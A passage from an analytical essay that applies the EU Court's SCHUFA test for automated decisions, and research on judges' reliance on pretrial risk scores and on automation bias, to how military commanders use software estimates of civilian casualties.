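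In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Governments seem to have shared the concern. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that their first compromise text appeared to drop the change to the article's structure, and the presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, confirmed in an April note that the prohibition would stay (Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026)).

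The April text did keep the clarification that an automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it, which matters to lenders. A draft that the Council of the EU (2026) discussed in June kept this too, and added that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. Neither point concerns whether a score counts as a decision, so SCHUFA would still have to fit its scoring into one of the exceptions. The clarification might help it use the contract exception, which covers contracts with "a data controller". That could include the bank, so a bureau might argue that its score is necessary for the bank's contract.

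None of this is law yet, so Article 22 and the Court's interpretation of it still apply. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament has adopted its own, and members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Parliament should be ready in February. Parliament's joint draft report of June largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

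### When a casualty estimate decides

The Court's test, whether the user "draws strongly" on the number, is useful outside credit because evidence about behaviour can settle it. If an army says its casualty estimates only inform commanders, its own records of what commanders did could show whether that is true.

Counting how often commanders follow the estimate can give a misleading picture of its influence. Suppose 900 of 1,000 proposed strikes are on isolated targets with a forecast of zero deaths, and commanders approve all 900. They would agree with the software at least 90% of the time even if they never looked at the estimate. The informative cases are those in which the estimate conflicts with the rest of the file.

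In the invented example below, two headquarters use the same software and the same cut-off of five deaths. Each has considered 100 proposed strikes of each kind listed.

| Forecast deaths | Target | Approved by headquarters A | Approved by headquarters B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Missile battery | 97 | 88 |
| 4 | Parked motorcycle | 96 | 2 |
| 6 | Missile battery | 3 | 81 |
| 6 | Parked motorcycle | 1 | 0 |

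At headquarters A, approval drops sharply between four and six expected deaths and hardly depends on the target, so the decision is determined by the estimate and a cut-off that somebody chose earlier. At headquarters B, the officers care mainly about what the strike would achieve, and two more expected deaths only occasionally change their minds. They are judging proportionality, though they may be too permissive about missile batteries.

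An army could also run an experiment in which officers receive the same file with different forecasts of deaths. Approvals should fall as the forecast rises. It would be a warning sign if officers reacted strongly to a rise from four to six, which crosses the cut-off, but not to one from six to twenty. It would also be a warning sign if they stuck with a forecast of zero when the file included footage of children entering the building. Researchers have tested judges' reliance on risk scores in comparable ways.

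Logs would add some evidence, since they could show whether officers opened the footage, how often they corrected the estimate, and whether their written reasons differ from one strike to the next. Time spent is weaker evidence, because an officer can look at a screen for ten minutes and then follow the estimate.

By this standard, the estimates that Israeli officers described in Gaza determined strikes on junior militants, since a forecast within the allowance was enough for the military to bomb a listed man's house. Under the American cut-off, by Gersten's account, a forecast below the limit came close to determining the outcome, but one above it had very little effect because Austin always approved a higher value.

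One weakness of the criterion is that it sets no numerical threshold for "strongly". The Court was told that banks refused almost everyone with an insufficient score, so it did not have to say what would follow if they refused 70%. The test is also easy to game. A bank could ask its clerks to consider one trivial extra fact about each applicant, and an army could ask officers to type a sentence about military advantage before they click. Both could then say that the number was only one factor among several. A rule that only requires the extra step would not expose this, but evidence from cases like those in the table would.

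### Responsibility, and the limits of the comparison

Someone who thinks the ruling blurs responsibility can build on SCHUFA's own defence. The bank chose the cut-off, earns the interest and could have asked the applicant for more information. In the earlier table, a 15% risk led to one refusal and two loans, so it is odd to say the bureau decided. The bureau may not know how a bank uses its scores, so whether it is making "decisions" depends on conduct it can't see. And if the score counts as the decision, a bank may feel entitled to tell a refused applicant to complain to SCHUFA.

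The ruling adds a responsible party without removing one, so the last worry rests on a misreading. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, writes that the duty to comply with Article 22 falls on the bureau "rather than just on the lender". The bureau can answer for how it made the forecast, and the bank for the cut-off it applied. The objection about unseen conduct is a good one, though a bureau could partly address it by contract, for example by requiring banks to report how often they lend to people with low scores.

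Blurred responsibility would be more dangerous in war, where a commander on trial would want the court to rule that the estimate counted as the decision. The law of war partly guards against this, because Article 57 binds planners as well as commanders. An analyst who prepares a casualty estimate could therefore have duties of care without reducing the commander's.

The legal rule doesn't carry over to targeting, because the GDPR does not govern it and Article 22 protects an identifiable person whose data a company has processed. A casualty estimate usually concerns whoever happens to be in a building. OQ could find out her score, dispute the entries and apply for another loan, but a family in a targeted building can't ask for human intervention or appeal afterwards.

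Credit scoring and targeting also differ in which error is more dangerous. A bad score led to OQ being refused credit, and a bank that refuses too many people leaves them where they were. In targeting, a forecast of civilian harm that is too low leads to an approval, and people die. An army that borrowed the Court's criterion should therefore check low estimates most closely, because commanders have the least reason to question them. It could also use its contracts to apply the Court's answer to the gap in protection, by requiring the supplier to keep the data and software version behind every estimate and to explain any of them to an investigator.

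## Pretrial risk scores and their effect on judges

The SCHUFA ruling depended on how strongly banks relied on a score. Researchers have measured how strongly American judges rely on risk scores when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Some judges receive only a forecast of the defendant's behavior, while others also receive advice on what to do. Comparing the two groups shows whether limiting a system to the facts makes a difference.

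### From a criminal record to advice

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, to be arrested again, or to be arrested for a violent crime. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* explains that it uses nine factors: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, and six factors concerning past convictions, sentences and missed court dates. The PSA does not use race or sex. Each factor adds a whole number of points, and the totals become scores from 1 to 6 for the first two outcomes and a yes-or-no flag for the third.

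The PSA only produces scores, and local officials draw up a separate table that matches them to advice, such as releasing the defendant or requiring cash bail, a deposit the defendant must pay to get out of jail. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the table in Dane County, Wisconsin, combined the scores with state law and the county's resources, policies and values. A score of 4 could therefore lead to advice to release a defendant in one county and to require cash bail in another.

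This is close to the division of labour in Denver, where experts rated the bullets and officials were supposed to set the weights. The forecast isn't free of values either, because it predicts arrests rather than crimes and so partly reflects where the police patrol.

### What a bare score does

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested whether a forecast without advice changes the values people apply. Green and Chen recruited 2,140 Americans online. About half considered criminal defendants, and the rest considered applicants for government home improvement loans. Some participants saw a risk estimate from 0% to 100%, and others saw only a short profile of the person.

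A score can change how risky someone seems, which is its purpose, but it can also change how much risk people will accept. To separate these effects, Green and Chen had a quarter of the participants estimate risks and the others make decisions, because asking everyone to do both would have made them all think about risk. They then used the first group's average estimates to infer how risky each person seemed to the second group.

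| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate that a defendant would offend or miss court | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Defendants detained | 44.5% | 42.1% |
| Average estimate that a borrower would default | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Loans refused | 22.1% | 23.1% |

The score made borrowers seem much safer, but participants refused about as many loans as before. Green and Chen's simulations suggest that refusals would have fallen to 14.9% if the score had changed only participants' estimates of risk. Green and Chen conclude that seeing a risk score made people more averse to risk.

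Participants who saw the score gave more weight to a defendant's risk. The score lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with an estimated risk of 30% and raised it by 8.7 points for one at 60%. In the simulations, this shift reduced detention for both Black and white defendants but widened the gap between them from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Participants didn't seem to notice the change, and those who saw the score were less likely to say that decisions should depend on risk.

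A weakness of the loan result is that only the participants who estimated risks could earn a bonus for accuracy, which gave them a reason to copy the score. If the participants who made decisions paid less attention to the score, borrowers never seemed as safe to them as the estimates imply, and they were somewhat less cautious than they appear. The result for defendants is harder to explain this way, because detention decisions did change.

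The participants also weren't judges. Green and Chen cite an experiment in which 340 judges passed simulated sentences. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a rich one. That experiment couldn't show whether the judges' values had changed or only their estimates. So the evidence that a factual input can shift people's values is good but not conclusive.

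### What a recommendation adds

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies the effect of recommendations separately from that of risk forecasts, which Kentucky's judges had already been receiving. A court officer would telephone a judge within 24 hours of an arrest, describe the case and often mention whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The judge decided within minutes. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, while the method of calculating risk stayed the same.

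Albright analysed about 131,000 cases. Before the law, 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants avoided money bail, and the law raised that share by about 15 percentage points. High-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing, saw no similar rise. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they seem to have done in only about 80% of cases before. After adjusting for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised the share of defendants just below the high-risk cut-off who avoided money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, a relative increase of 30% to 40% from a baseline of 16%.

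The recommendation affected decisions even for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges already knew these defendants were low-risk, yet the share of lenient decisions rose from 66% to about 81%.

Albright argues that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for the judge. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may face public anger, but nobody can tell whether a person in jail would have behaved well outside. If the legislature recommended the release, the judge can share the blame.

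In a simplified version of Albright's model, suppose that requiring money bail leads to detention half the time, and that the judge treats a detention as a cost of 2. Money bail then has an average cost of 1. Release has an average cost of p × B, where p is the probability that the defendant offends or misses court, and B is the blame the judge would face. The judge requires money when

p × B > 1, or p > 1 / B.

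If B is 5, the threshold is 20%, and a defendant with a 30% risk has to pay. If the recommendation halves the blame to 2.5, the threshold rises to 40% and the same defendant goes free, even though neither the forecast nor the judge's opinion of jail has changed.

Albright inferred this motive from the pattern of decisions rather than measuring it. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature, or because they had to give a reason for overriding it, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* offers some support for the role of blame. It found that judges up for re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, and that their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

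A recommendation can thus protect the person who follows it, but it also gives critics something definite to dispute. Kentucky's law applied to about 90% of defendants, although judges had been releasing only about a third without money bail. Matching that practice would have required a cut-off of about 4 points on the state's 24-point scale, but the law effectively set it at 14. Voters could see that choice and object to it, whereas nobody voted for the shift that Green and Chen found, and the people it affected didn't know it had happened.

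### The randomised trial in Dane County

Dane County tested the score and the advice together. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court official deciding on bail and the prosecution and defence lawyers received both in a randomly chosen half of hearings. Griffin and colleagues found that decisions moved modestly towards the advice. The figures below are for defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new criminal activity.

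| Decision | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Release without payment | 58% | 45% |
| Bail of up to $500 | 19% | 30% |
| Higher bail | 23% | 25% |

The tool had no detectable effect on new crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities. Among all defendants, 28% were involved in new criminal activity in cases with the tool and 27% in cases without it. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the scores didn't separate risky from safe defendants well, and that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of people. If bail affects so few people, even a perfect forecast couldn't have helped much.

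*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases from the same trial. Decisions matched the tool's advice in about 75% of cases when the official saw it and 70% when the official didn't. Only the difference, about 5.6 points, measures the tool's influence.

Seeing the advice didn't reduce the official's error rate, and following it automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. Whether the official or the tool did better also depended on how bad each mistake was considered to be. For missed court dates, the data favoured the official once unnecessary bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as a wrongful release. Below that ratio, the data were inconclusive. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data clearly favoured the tool.

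They also gave the tool's inputs to the language model Llama 3 and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too was harsher than the official, and it made more mistakes overall. Llama 3 is now very old, and it saw only a short list of facts, whereas the official heard lawyers argue. The test also measured only how well the model decided alone, so it doesn't show how a judge would respond to advice from a current model. That advice would come with fluent reasons, which might be harder to ignore than a number.

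Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the wider research and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Albright's increase of 30% to 40% amounted to only about five or six percentage points for defendants near the cut-off, much like the change in agreement in Dane County. A decision not to require money also doesn't always change who is in jail, since some defendants would have paid. That may be partly why the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms built on risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little to no effect on incarceration.

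### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias can lead people to do something wrong because a machine recommended it, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, a commander might bomb a misidentified house on a system's recommendation, or never look for civilians because no alert appeared.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen, even while thinking about the question. In a 1974 study, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what share of the UN's members were African countries. The median answer was 25% after the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% after it stopped at 65. An officer who starts from a forecast of four deaths may likewise adjust it too little after seeing children in the video.

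People can also trust a machine too little. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In Dane County, by contrast, the tool alone did worse than the human, but the quality of both tools and judges can vary from place to place. Responses can also depend on the score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones.

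It can be hard to tell afterwards whether people trusted a wrong output or rejected a correct one. The crew of the USS Vincennes seemed to have trusted a wrong label when they shot down an Iranian airliner, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's system correctly identified the aircraft and the crew rejected its output.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a similar task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a suggestion, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Automation bias followed the Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. A short introduction to AI could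 therefore make an officer trust it too much.

In May 2025 the researchers gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer if they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, while this made little difference to civilians.

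This is encouraging, but the civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so the cadets' military training may not explain the whole difference.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably misleading because it seems to include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch. The analysis includes 516 trials, close to the total of about 519 we would expect if 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44% of them.

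### What reduces over-reliance

Making a system more accurate doesn't eliminate automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors from automation bias with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Checking a system that is nearly always right seems a waste of time, so commanders may be least prepared for the rare mistakes of the best software.

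Explanations of an AI system's output also often help less than expected. According to a 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues summarise, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The more effective designs made users think critically and check the output against something else.

One way to reduce over-reliance on a machine is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment cited in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), found that such "cognitive forcing" can help. But participants liked the most effective designs least, so a busy headquarters might soon switch them off. Answering first also doesn't eliminate over-reliance. Participants in the aircraft experiment always did so, and some still switched from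 a correct answer to a wrong one.

A commander could write down how many civilian deaths a target would justify before seeing the estimate. This would leave a record of that judgment and keep the estimate from anchoring it. The practice would be less useful if the commander could later change the number without explanation.

Asking people to justify overriding the machine, a popular safeguard, may make them defer to it more if they can agree without giving reasons. An army that wants independent judgment should ask for reasons in both cases. It could also show the software's test results for similar buildings beside each estimate, since the cadets paid attention to such results.

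Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that showing judges advice only when it was likely to help would have reduced the error rate in Dane County by only about one percentage point, even under the best rule of this kind they considered.

### From judges to commanders

A bail judge, like a commander, must decide quickly and with incomplete information whether to accept a risk to other people, and can be blamed for choosing badly. But a defendant, unlike a civilian near a target, has a lawyer who can challenge the score in front of the judge. This may partly explain the small effects in Dane County, so a targeting system might influence officers more.

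The direction of the effect could also depend on what the score measures. Green and Chen's participants gave more weight to the danger that the score measured. If officers respond in the same way, a prominent forecast of civilian deaths could make them more careful, while a prominent score for how dangerous a target is could make them more willing to strike. Both are factual inputs, so an army that displays only facts still has to decide which ones to show. It should probably display expected civilian harm at least as clearly as the threat.

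Blame may matter more to commanders than to judges, because commanders' mistakes are worse. In Kentucky, the advice protected judges from blame when they released people. Software that called an attack "proportionate" would protect an officer who killed civilians, while advice to hold fire would protect an officer whose restraint allowed another rocket launch. Someone who accepts Albright's explanation could therefore let software recommend restraint but never approve an attack. The danger, as with Arkin's governor, is that officers would come to treat the absence of a warning as approval.

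The cadets' results apply mainly to the factual part of the work. An aircraft is either friendly or hostile, so the researchers could count mistakes, which nobody can do for proportionality judgments. The cadets also had no superior demanding more targets. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures requiring personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants could cause harm even if no operator were biased. Israeli officers who allege rubber-stamping in Gaza describe that kind of pressure.

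An army could run Green and Chen's experiment with its own officers. Some would estimate the civilian harm from hypothetical strikes, others would decide whether to attack, and half of each group would see the software's forecast. Another group could see both the forecast and a recommendation. The army could then find out, before using the system in a war, whether a forecast or a recommendation leads officers to accept more civilian deaths for the same target.
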